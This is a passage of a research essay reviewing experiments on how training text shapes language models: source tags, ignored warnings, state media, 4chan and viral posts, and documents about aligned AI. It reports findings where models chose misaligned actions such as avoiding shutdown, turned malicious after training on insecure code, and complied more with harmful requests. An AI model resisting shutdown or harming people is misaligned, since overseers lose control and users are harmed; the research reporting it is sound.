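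### Two tags and a set of aliases

None of these experiments tested whether a model gives less credit to claims from unreliable sources. Researchers usually test this by training a model on invented claims and then asking it related questions without mentioning the training documents. If the model answers as though a claim were true, they say it "believes" the claim, as shorthand for this pattern of answers.

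The early hopeful result comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. One kind stated who an alias referred to, after one of two meaningless tags. The other consisted of questions and answers about the alias.

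For example, a statement with the first tag might be that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and the questions would show that xyz was a queen, which fits. A statement with the second tag might be that "abc" is Socrates, but the questions would show that abc lived in Britain. Statements with the first tag were always right in this way and those with the second were always wrong, which the model could discover only by comparing separate documents.

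In a second stage, the model read statements about new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions confirmed or contradicted them, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Afterwards, it still answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their statements had the reliable tag. It had learned from a source's record how much to take from that source's later claims, which is what the proposal needs a labelled model to do.

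Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant. It grew as the tags became better predictors of truth and disappeared when the tags were unrelated to truth. It was stronger in larger models. A weak version also appeared in a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so the effect doesn't depend on pretraining with ordinary text.

However, the effect appeared only when the famous person's name came last in the statement. It weakened when training averaged over more examples before each update, and pretraining averages over millions of tokens per update. On one test, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The experiments all used toy data, and nobody knows how much the results carry over to web pages.

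Learning to trust a source can also lead a model to believe the source's mistakes. When statements with the first tag were true 95% of the time, the model tended to believe the false ones more than true statements with the second tag, even though questions in its training data contradicted those false statements and supported the true ones. A model that had learned to trust a leading journal this strongly might keep believing the retracted paper about signing forms, even with the evidence against it in its training data.

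### Warnings that models ignored

Explicit warnings can fail to stop a model from learning false claims, though they might be expected to work better than meaningless tags. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) fine-tuned models on documents that presented fabricated claims and warned readers not to believe them. Training raised the models' rate of belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%.

One of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes the training documents, which included an invented Reddit argument about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. A strongly worded notice before and after each document said that none of it had happened. Models readily treat the story as false when similar documents and warnings are in a prompt, but training on them makes models treat it as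 true.

Penman repeated the test with a smaller model of 8 billion parameters. After training on documents with warnings, the model treated the claims as fictional in about 9% of its answers, which was no better overall than after training on the same documents without warnings. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that a model trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct almost as often as one trained on unlabelled examples.

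The way models learn offers a partial explanation. The notice is short, but the document after it has hundreds of words that treat Sheeran's victory as fact, and training rewards the model for predicting all of them. The model could learn to expect those words only after a notice, but it is easier to make them more likely everywhere. Penman reports that training tends to drift towards the easier solution even when a model starts with the other one. Labelling is attractive because it leaves the text unchanged, but that also leaves the false story for the model to predict. A document that simply said Sheeran didn't win would contain no such story.

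A source label is milder than these warnings because it only identifies where a claim comes from, such as an anonymous forum, and leaves the model to infer that the claim may be wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 documents per false claim, mixed with ordinary web pages. One version of the documents credited the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular.

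The model believed the claims about equally in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some of the tests, though it also made the documents more generic. So the model's beliefs responded slightly to how expert a document sounded and hardly at all to its stated source. Slocum and colleagues didn't include a version that credited the claims to obviously disreputable sources, so they tested only whether reputable sources increase belief.

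The content mattered more. Belief was stronger when the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. It usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and plausible claims needed fewer than absurd ones.

Penman did find a way to make a model store the source of a claim. Each training document produces a set of adjustments to the model, and Penman trained a small add-on program to alter those adjustments before they took effect. With this program, a model trained on documents that carried no warnings treated their claims as fictional about 91% of the time. Another version of the program taught the model that the documents were test material planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Models trained with this version rejected most of the claims and sometimes named Redwood as the reason, but didn't mention Redwood when answering unrelated questions.

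This shows that a model can keep a claim linked to its source, but ordinary training on labelled text doesn't reliably teach it to. Penman tested the method only by fine-tuning one fairly small model. A developer would also have to decide in advance which documents to treat as fiction, which is easy for an invented Olympic victory but hard for most of the web.

### Weighing a source in the prompt

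Recognising a flat warning is easier than judging how far to trust a real publication. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site gave a particular figure, and recorded how much the model changed its answer. The 132 sites had reliability scores from Lin and colleagues' combined ratings.

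The models shifted their answers about as far for unreliable sites as for reliable ones, whereas a sensible reader would shift further for the reliable ones. A site's popularity affected the models roughly twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much influence. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources. Simple instructions, such as asking a model to rate the site before answering, helped, which suggests that the models have some information about reliability but don't use it unless asked.

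Telling a model to disregard a source isn't fully effective either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a Reuters article and one from an unknown source, and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. The unreliable article still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answering multiple-choice questions moved towards an answer suggested by a predictor even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time, which should have ruled that answer out.

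Labelling documents in training is meant to teach a harder version of the same skill. The model would have to weigh a source it was trained on months earlier, even when the question doesn't mention that source.

### A label's record, and the number of repetitions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result can be reconciled with *Negation Neglect*. They measured the difference in how much a model believed two sources, whereas *Negation Neglect* measured how much a model believed in total. Even in the alias experiment, the model absorbed some of the information marked with the unreliable tag. A model could believe a bad source slightly less than a good one and still believe almost everything it was trained on.

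The two experiments also differ in how often each claim appeared in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a brief statement for each alias, while the Sheeran story appeared in about 10,000 documents. In ordinary text, a claim repeated in thousands of documents is usually true, so this much repetition may outweigh the slight effect of an unreliable source. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim in a prompt could also outweigh its source's credibility.

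How reliable a label has been in training may matter even more. In the alias experiment, the model had already read many statements with each tag, along with evidence that showed whether they were right. The fine-tuning documents about Sheeran contained no such evidence that stories with this kind of warning turn out to be false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It trained a model on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked field at the start of each document. Afterwards the model tended to believe new false facts that appeared in the same field of a prompt, and it did so more often the more facts it had trained on. The field predicted what a document would contain, not whether it was true, but the model evidently came to rely on it because its predictions had been accurate in training.

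The stage of training could matter too. Mayne, Slocum and Penman all fine-tuned models that had already finished pretraining, and brief training on new documents may not teach a model much about their sources. Pretraining gives a model far more chances to learn how reliable a labelled source is, because a site's address appears on many pages and other sites confirm or contradict what those pages say. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues got their main result from fine-tuning, so the stage can't be the only reason for the disagreement.

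If a source's track record is what matters, labels should work best for sources whose claims can often be checked against other documents, such as news sites reporting the same election, and worst for claims that only one source can make. No other text confirms or refutes a Mumsnet user's statement that she is cold, or an engineer's anonymous claim that a product is unsafe. A model would have to rely on the forum's record on other subjects.

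### Testing labels on an invented country

To test whether labels help a model learn to discount unreliable sources, researchers could pretrain small models on ordinary text plus thousands of articles about a fictional country. Half of the country's news sites would be right 95% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, but all would write in the same style. Census tables and court records elsewhere in the training data would confirm or contradict most of the claims, so a model could learn how accurate each site is. For each remaining claim, the only evidence would come from either the more accurate sites or the less accurate ones.

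After a final stage of training on unlabelled text and ordinary post-training, the researchers would ask the model about those remaining claims without mentioning a source. A model that had learned which sites were reliable would assign about 95% confidence to claims from the better sites and 60% to claims from the worse ones. The important comparison is with a model trained on the same text and the same number of labels, but with the labels shuffled at random among the documents so that they carried no information about reliability.

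They should also train a model with the worse sites removed. It couldn't repeat those sites' errors, but it would have no data on the true events that only those sites had reported. Comparing it with the labelled model would show how much of that information labelling preserves. They could also make some articles on each site signed and more reliable than the rest, to test whether labelling the author adds anything to labelling the address.

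The number of articles that repeat each claim should range from one to several thousand. The alias experiment suggests that labels would make a difference when few articles repeat a claim, and *Negation Neglect* suggests that the difference would disappear when many do. If it disappeared after only a few dozen articles, a developer who wanted a model to doubt a source would have to leave out most of that source's text.

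## Whether more accountable text makes a model behave better

Training text shows a model how people write and behave, whether or not the model also learns which sources to believe. A model trained on more text by careful authors might check its reasoning and admit doubt by default, even on subjects those authors never covered. That would be a much bigger benefit than learning a few more true facts. It would happen only if the model picks up the authors' habits in training, which is the third of the four things the proposal needs.

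### Imitating careful authors

To predict the next sentence of a document well, a model has to infer what sort of person is writing it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

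Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from training that has strangely broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to say it wanted to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the model more likely to take on a malicious character. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious, even though the code was the same.

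There is also evidence in models' internal activity, where researchers found a pattern that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. The pattern already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

The strongest case for weighting text by accountability is that if the Assistant draws on the helpful professionals in the training text, making those professionals more careful on average should make the Assistant more careful too. Marks and colleagues make a narrower recommendation, to add stories about admirable AI systems so that the Assistant has better role models.

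### Why the mix might not matter

One objection is that a model must be able to recognise bad conduct to avoid it. A model trained only on honest letters would have little basis for recognising a scam. Longpre and colleagues (2023), cited in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. But exposure to bad conduct also has risks, since the *Negation Neglect* experiment showed that models can adopt misconduct from examples that warn against it.

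Another objection is that post-training may decide the outcome whatever the pretraining text was like. Suppose the Assistant could turn out to be either a careful character or a merely polished one, and treat post-training as evidence about which:

final odds = starting odds × strength of evidence

The starting odds are the odds, after pretraining, that the Assistant is a careful character. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the post-training examples would be if the Assistant were careful than if it were not. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 4, and extra accountable text raises them to 1 to 2. If the strength is 100, the extra text hardly matters, because it raises the chance of a careful Assistant only from 96% to 98%. If the examples fit both characters equally well, the strength is 1, and the extra text raises the chance from 20% to 33%.

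Real training is more complicated, but the calculation suggests that pretraining text matters most for traits that post-training doesn't test. For example, people who rate a model's answers can easily tell whether an answer is polite, but often can't tell whether it left out something awkward.

The whole account may also become less accurate over time. Anthropic, which developed the persona selection model, says that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like any character from their pretraining text.

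### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li and colleagues tested the first objection. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from the filtered web collection C4 and varying amounts from the anonymous image board 4chan. The 4chan share of the mix ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. They trained each version twice, had the models respond to 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, and used an automatic service to score the responses for toxicity from 0 to 100.

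On one of the test sets, ToxiGen, the scores with and without 4chan text were:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

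Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With every treatment in the table, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained on none, though fine-tuning on example answers made very little difference. Steering worked best at 10%. At higher percentages, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained on no 4chan text.

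Li and colleagues think this happens because a model has limited room for separate concepts. If toxic text is rare, the model's internal pattern for toxicity overlaps with its patterns for unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those too. More toxic text makes the toxicity pattern more distinct. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of the model trained with none.

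With strong steering, the 10% model got the lowest score in the table, but its error at predicting ordinary text rose from 2.62 to 3.23. With weak steering, its error rose only to 2.65, and it still scored lower on ToxiGen than the clean model did with strong steering. But on the other test set, the clean model with strong steering scored 13.3, lower than the 20.1 of the 10% model with weak steering. The 10% model's advantage therefore depends on the test and on how much added prediction error a developer will accept.

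This experiment varied the amount of 4chan text, which is not only anonymous but also abusive, quickly written and about different subjects from C4. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on the same amount of polite anonymous text, such as threads from Mumsnet, so their results can't separate the effect of anonymity from that of abuse. They also studied only one trait, civility, in a very small model.

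It's unclear whether the same approach would work for carelessness or dishonesty. To find the pattern for toxicity, researchers need texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and a reader can usually tell which by reading them. Carelessness and dishonesty are much harder to label. Still, the results are a reason to reduce the weight of bad text instead of removing all of it.

### Training on popular posts

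Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, studied how further training on posts from X affects a finished model. They defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. In the second, a language model sorted posts into junk and good ones based on content such as clickbait and exaggerated claims.

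They trained four models on junk or control posts, using the same number of tokens for each, and then repeated a short round of instruction training. For the first definition, the results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Test | Before training on posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
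| Compliance with harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

Training on the control posts also made the model worse on all four tests and accounts for about half of the increase in psychopathy. Some of the damage therefore came from further training on posts of any kind. The additional damage from junk seems to come largely from the model answering without working through the problem. The junk-trained model had not reasoned at all before giving 84% of its wrong answers on the science questions.

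Xing and colleagues then gave the junk-trained model ten times as much instruction training, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Its gap with the original model narrowed from about 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions, from about 23 to 9 on long texts, and from about 27 to 17.4 on harmful requests. This partial recovery supports the view that post-training doesn't simply erase what came before, although the instruction data was a small public collection and a large developer could do much more.

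The experiment varied length and popularity, neither of which measures accountability. When Xing and colleagues separated the two, popularity did more harm to reasoning (a loss of 16.6 points, against 10.0 for shortness), while shortness did more harm to safety and the handling of long texts. The popular posts may even have had more accountable authors than the control posts, which nobody had answered, because someone whose posts get 500 reactions probably has an audience and a reputation to lose.

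Sorting posts by content instead produced smaller and less consistent effects. Replacing a fifth of the junk posts chosen by content with good ones was enough to bring Llama's reasoning score back to the control group's level. A developer might therefore get more from limiting the share of short, viral posts than from finding out who wrote them.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

The largest improvements in behaviour have come from adding text about how an AI system should act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers tested this with questions that describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. For many of the questions, language models had written thousands of training documents about AI systems in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. Other questions, based on textbooks, had no matching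 documents. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned something more general than specific answers. The improvement also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the aligned documents. However, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, not AI systems seeking power. They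 therefore provided little evidence about this trait, and under the odds formula, pretraining should matter most in that case.

These results give some support to both sides of the argument about imitation. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. But after post-training, the model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, as Li and colleagues' results would suggest. The documents about aligned AI often described the AI considering a bad action before rejecting it, so they also taught the model about bad conduct.

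*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) went further by adding the desired character's voice to the training text. The researchers wrote a set of principles and had a language model insert short first-person comments based on them into about 10% of documents, adding up to only 0.55% of the tokens. All models then had the same post-training on answers written in that character.

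In a 3-billion-parameter model, comments throughout pretraining cut the rate of risky choices in moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points compared with a model trained without them. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining produced no such gain. The model with early comments also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its priorities, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. In a smaller model trained on less text, the gain in the dilemmas was only about 2 points, so small experiments could miss such an effect.

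*Alignment Pretraining* reports a different result on timing. Adding documents in only the last 1% of pretraining left the post-trained model with a misalignment rate of 15.2%, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The two experiments used different tests and kinds of text, and neither team repeated its large training runs, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Two other findings from Minder and colleagues are less encouraging for the proposal. The gain in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers matched the character in the comments; with ordinary answers, the model didn't connect the character to the Assistant. In tests with the smaller model, third-person comments did little to make the model follow the principles. Accountable human text has neither advantage, because nothing in it presents the author as the Assistant.

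Training on unrelated material also weakened the effect. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of the models did worse on the value tests, though those with early comments still did better than the others. Mixing in a small number of safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

Both teams varied what the text said about good conduct, and language models wrote all of the added text. No human author was accountable for it, and each document took seconds to produce. The most successful attempts to improve behaviour through pretraining thus used text that would score very low on both accountability and publication cost.

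### Which text supports social reasoning

A developer who cuts low-accountability text may also remove text that the model needs. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a training collection support different abilities. They sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 groups by topic and format, such as forum questions about social life, and estimated how strongly training on each group would push OLMo3-7B, an open model, towards the right answers on four tests.

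SocialIQA tests understanding of how people feel and what they are likely to do in everyday situations. The text that influenced performance on it was very different from the text that influenced performance on the other three tests, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social science knowledge. Its pattern of influence correlated with theirs at 0.06 to 0.22, while theirs correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Understanding everyday behavior apparently takes quite different knowledge from what social scientists have written.

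Of the 20 most helpful groups for SocialIQA, half were conversational text, with a lot of "I" and "you", and half were longer explanatory text. The most helpful group combined literature with customer support, but it counted against the right answers on the other tests.

To check these estimates, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn either the influential groups or random text on the same topics. Unlearning the influential groups lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random text did. The effect was weak or absent on the other tests. When they repeated the work on two other open models, unlearning again had selective effects, but the useful groups differed between training collections, so a developer can't simply reuse the list from one collection for another.

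The groups are based on topic and format, not authorship. A customer support reply may come from an employee whose manager can read it, and a novel may have taken years to write and passed an editor. But a developer who gave more weight to edited text would probably favour articles over conversation. The model could then lose some of the understanding of people it needs to notice that someone is upset or has misunderstood an answer.

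### Honesty and polish

Accountable text includes advertising, legal disclaimers, press releases and the output of state media. Many of its authors are careful mainly to avoid blame. If someone asks a model trained on their writing whether tirzepatide can make a person feel cold, it might answer, "Feeling cold is not listed among the common side effects. Please consult your healthcare provider." That answer is defensible, but a more candid one would mention the 5% cutoff for listing side effects in the trial's table and the users who reported feeling cold, without claiming that the drug is the cause.

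Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. They predict that training the assistant to deny having instructions will make it more willing to lie in general, but that training it to say it can't share them will not. By the same reasoning, a model could learn dishonesty from a spokesperson who falsely claims to know nothing about a problem, but learn only discretion from one who declines to comment.

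TruthfulQA, the usual test of truthfulness, wouldn't measure much of this, because a model can avoid repeating a myth without volunteering anything useful. In the first results that OpenAI reported, in 2021, the best model was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions and people on 94%. The largest models generally did worst, which makes sense if they had learned common misconceptions from human text.

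TruthfulQA scores can be misleading. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned a model on 4chan posts, and it scored higher on the test than GPT-J and GPT-3. He announced that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model", but admitted that the result might only reflect the test's shortcomings (Fortune, 2022). In *Automated Trolling*, Vee (2022) treats the experiment as a criticism of the test.

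Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. This weakness could help explain the result, since a model trained on text in which people often contradict each other might do well for that reason alone.

Joshi and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on how a model could learn honesty from its sources. They suggest that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model groups these sources into a truthful character. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on truthful answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions, then asked it the rest, which covered unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. Training on false answers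 reduced the figure to 10%.

Fine-tuning the model on the same number of correct answers to trivia questions did not have this effect, and its score fell to 24%. Trivia questions don't usually have a popular wrong answer, so they give a model no practice in rejecting one. Much accountable text may have the same limitation. A railway timetable is accurate and its publisher is answerable for it, but it probably wouldn't teach a model to reject a popular myth.

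In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained tiny models on arithmetic written by invented authors. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, and the authors differed in which they tended to use. When some authors were reliable with every symbol and others with none, the model could predict that an author with a good record would also be right about a symbol that author had not used in training. When each author was reliable with a different set of symbols, the model couldn't do this consistently, and it even predicted that the most reliable new author would be wrong.

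Preference falsification would make accountable authors honest about some subjects and not others. A model trained on their writing could learn the same pattern, and be reliable about boiling points but evasive about an employer's product. Joshi and colleagues also warn that the features their models used might be superficial. A model that identifies truthful authors by their formal style could treat a misleading but well-written press release as truthful.

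*Verifiable by Design* (2024) comes closest to showing that a good source makes a model more truthful. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to prefer answers that quoted more from Wikipedia, without rewarding correctness. Its truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose, and they think Wikipedia's reliability is the likely reason. But its answers also became slightly less informative, and it seemed more willing to decline to answer, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. The researchers didn't train the same model to quote an unreliable source, which would have been the obvious comparison.

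No known experiment has trained models on text whose authors differed only in accountability and then compared the models' honesty, calibration (for example, whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Alignment Pretraining* included some questions about deception and sycophancy, but it varied the documents' content about AI, not who wrote them.

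### The comparison nobody has made

Researchers could get much closer to an answer with existing text. The Huffington Post's comments are a good candidate, because the site changed its identity rules twice while people went on discussing the news. Researchers could further train three copies of one model on these comments, one for each period: disposable names, durable names and Facebook names. Xing and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with about 1.2 million tokens, so the site's 45 million comments should be more than enough.

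The three sets of comments should match in subject, length and style. But matching style could remove part of what the researchers want to study, because careful people may write differently. They should therefore train one group of models on comments matched for style and another on comments that aren't. If only the comments with unmatched styles made a difference, the models would probably have learned a polished style.

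Training on comments from people who wrote under more than one rule would show whether a change in authors' behaviour carries over to the model. Training on everyone's comments would add the selection effect, which would also be present in a developer's data. A fourth copy of the model should train on none of the comments, since even the control posts in Xing and colleagues' study changed their models. All four copies should get the same post-training, with tests before and after.

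The tests should include questions whose true answers would embarrass a company, a government or the user. They should also check whether a model includes important facts the user didn't ask for, and whether it abandons a correct answer when the user objects. If the imitation argument is right, a model trained on text written under durable names should be more careful than one trained on text written under disposable names. If people are less candid when their friends can read what they write, the model trained on comments under Facebook names should do worse on the embarrassing questions, even if it is more polite.

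To measure what editing adds, which comments can't show, researchers could train one model on biology preprints and another on the published versions of the same papers. Both versions would have the same named authors, subjects and experiments, so the comparison would mostly isolate the effect of journal review. Carneiro and colleagues found only slight differences between preprints and published versions, so any effect on the model is likely to be small. The researchers would need to train each model several times to distinguish it from chance.

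## Whose views gain when published sources count for more

If a developer gives published text more weight, the model learns more about the opinions and experiences of people who get published, who aren't a random sample of everyone with something to say. One thing the model could lose is the perspective of people who don't get published, and studies of existing filters and collections give some idea of how large that loss might be.

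### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues used their rebuilt GPT-3 filter to score 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Each school has a known location, so the researchers could compare its average score with census data.

The filter's preference for wealthier and more urban places extended to better-educated areas and larger schools, but each effect was modest. Average scores rose by one percentage point with any of these differences:

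- 14 percentage points more of the population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with degrees
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

The effects add up for a school at a disadvantage on every measure. By the same estimates, a school in an entirely rural county would score about 13 points lower than a school with eight times as many students in an entirely urban county, if homes in the urban school's area were worth four times as much and the share of graduates there was 40 percentage points higher. But all the measures together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

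Subject and style had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using words like "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, which would count against a post that begins "I'm cold all the time."

The evidence that the filter didn't distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones is a non-significant difference in scores (p = 0.085), which alone doesn't prove that the scores were the same. But if the test used all of the roughly 17,600 articles, the p-value implies that at any cutoff, the shares of the two groups that passed would have differed by at most about two percentage points.

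That filter dates from 2020, and many later ones work differently. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training text, lists 16 filters. Some measure how closely text resembles Wikipedia, and others use a language model to judge quality. FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational value kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

Other filters have been uneven too. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) summarises earlier audits, one of which found that the word blocklist for the C4 collection was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalised groups. These audits don't show how a filter for educational value would treat a rural school's newspaper. Testing this would mean collecting the articles again, because Gururangan and colleagues withheld them to protect the students' privacy.

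Existing selection methods seem to have had little effect on the political direction of training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled four pretraining collections and used language models to classify the documents. About 5% of the documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. The collections' positions on eight policy issues correlated at 0.96 on average, although the strength of the leaning differed between collections on some issues.

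The positions in the text also correlated with the answers of models trained on it, at 0.88 on average. This comparison covered only eight issues and wasn't an experiment, so it can't show that the text caused the answers. The developers of these collections also didn't weight text by whether its authors were accountable. Doing so might change the balance more.

### Newspapers that answer to the state

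An article in a Chinese party newspaper has a high publication cost and a highly accountable author, because an editor approved it, it cost money to produce, and it could end its author's career. But the author answers to the state, so the pressure that discourages a careless mistake about a drug trial also discourages an accurate report of a protest.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran six studies of how such text affects models. The studies of Chinese text used 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

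The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training collection drawn from web crawls. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) shared long sequences of words with the state articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Developers of commercial models don't publish their training text, so the second study tested whether the models had memorised it. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases common on the Chinese web.

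The third study, an experiment, comes closest to testing what would happen if a developer gave such text more weight. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar subjects and dates, or ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model nearly 80% of the time gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did. The other two kinds also made answers more favourable, but had a smaller effect.

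After training on 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered "Is China an autocracy?" by describing China as a democratic country. The model trained on ordinary web pages still described it as an autocratic state. The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in Japanese, which shares some characters with Chinese. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so the same articles might have less influence on a model that had been trained on plenty.

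In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The gap was no smaller in larger models. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

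The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more answers in its main language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

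People writing freely in Chinese may also be kinder to China than people writing in English, which could explain some or all of the difference in the language comparisons. The Llama 2 experiment makes it less likely that this explains all of it, but can't show how much state text matters in a commercial model. The main tests used models that are now old, although Waight and colleagues published repeats of the memorisation and language studies with newer models on the project's website.

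Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. If a developer halved the weight of those sites, the other 88% would keep their full weight. But doubling the weight of edited newspapers would give the scripts more influence.

### State media in small languages

A dataset from October 2026 shows how much this varies by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. About half are repeats from different crawls. The dataset counts broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as state media, but separates them from outlets whose editorial line the state controls.

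State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and 58.5% of those came from controlled outlets, so controlled outlets supplied about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. That figure covers every government's outlets, not only China's. State media supplied over 6% of pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic, none of them from controlled outlets, and only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl.

If a developer gave state media four times the weight of other text because it is edited, its share of the English training text would rise from at most 0.6% to at most 2.4%. Its share of the Uyghur text would rise from 17.8% to about 46%, and a model could then depend on governments for about half of its knowledge of Uyghur affairs.

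Combining the media of rival governments doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues asked four models which country various disputed territories belong to and let them search state media. The models' answers were more consistent across languages when they could draw on the media of every country claiming a territory than when they used one country's media. But the answers agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact.

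### What TildeOpen removed

The developers of TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages made by the Latvian company Tilde, responded by blocking sites known for disinformation, including outlets under European Union sanctions (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). They regard blocking the sanctioned outlets as a legal duty.

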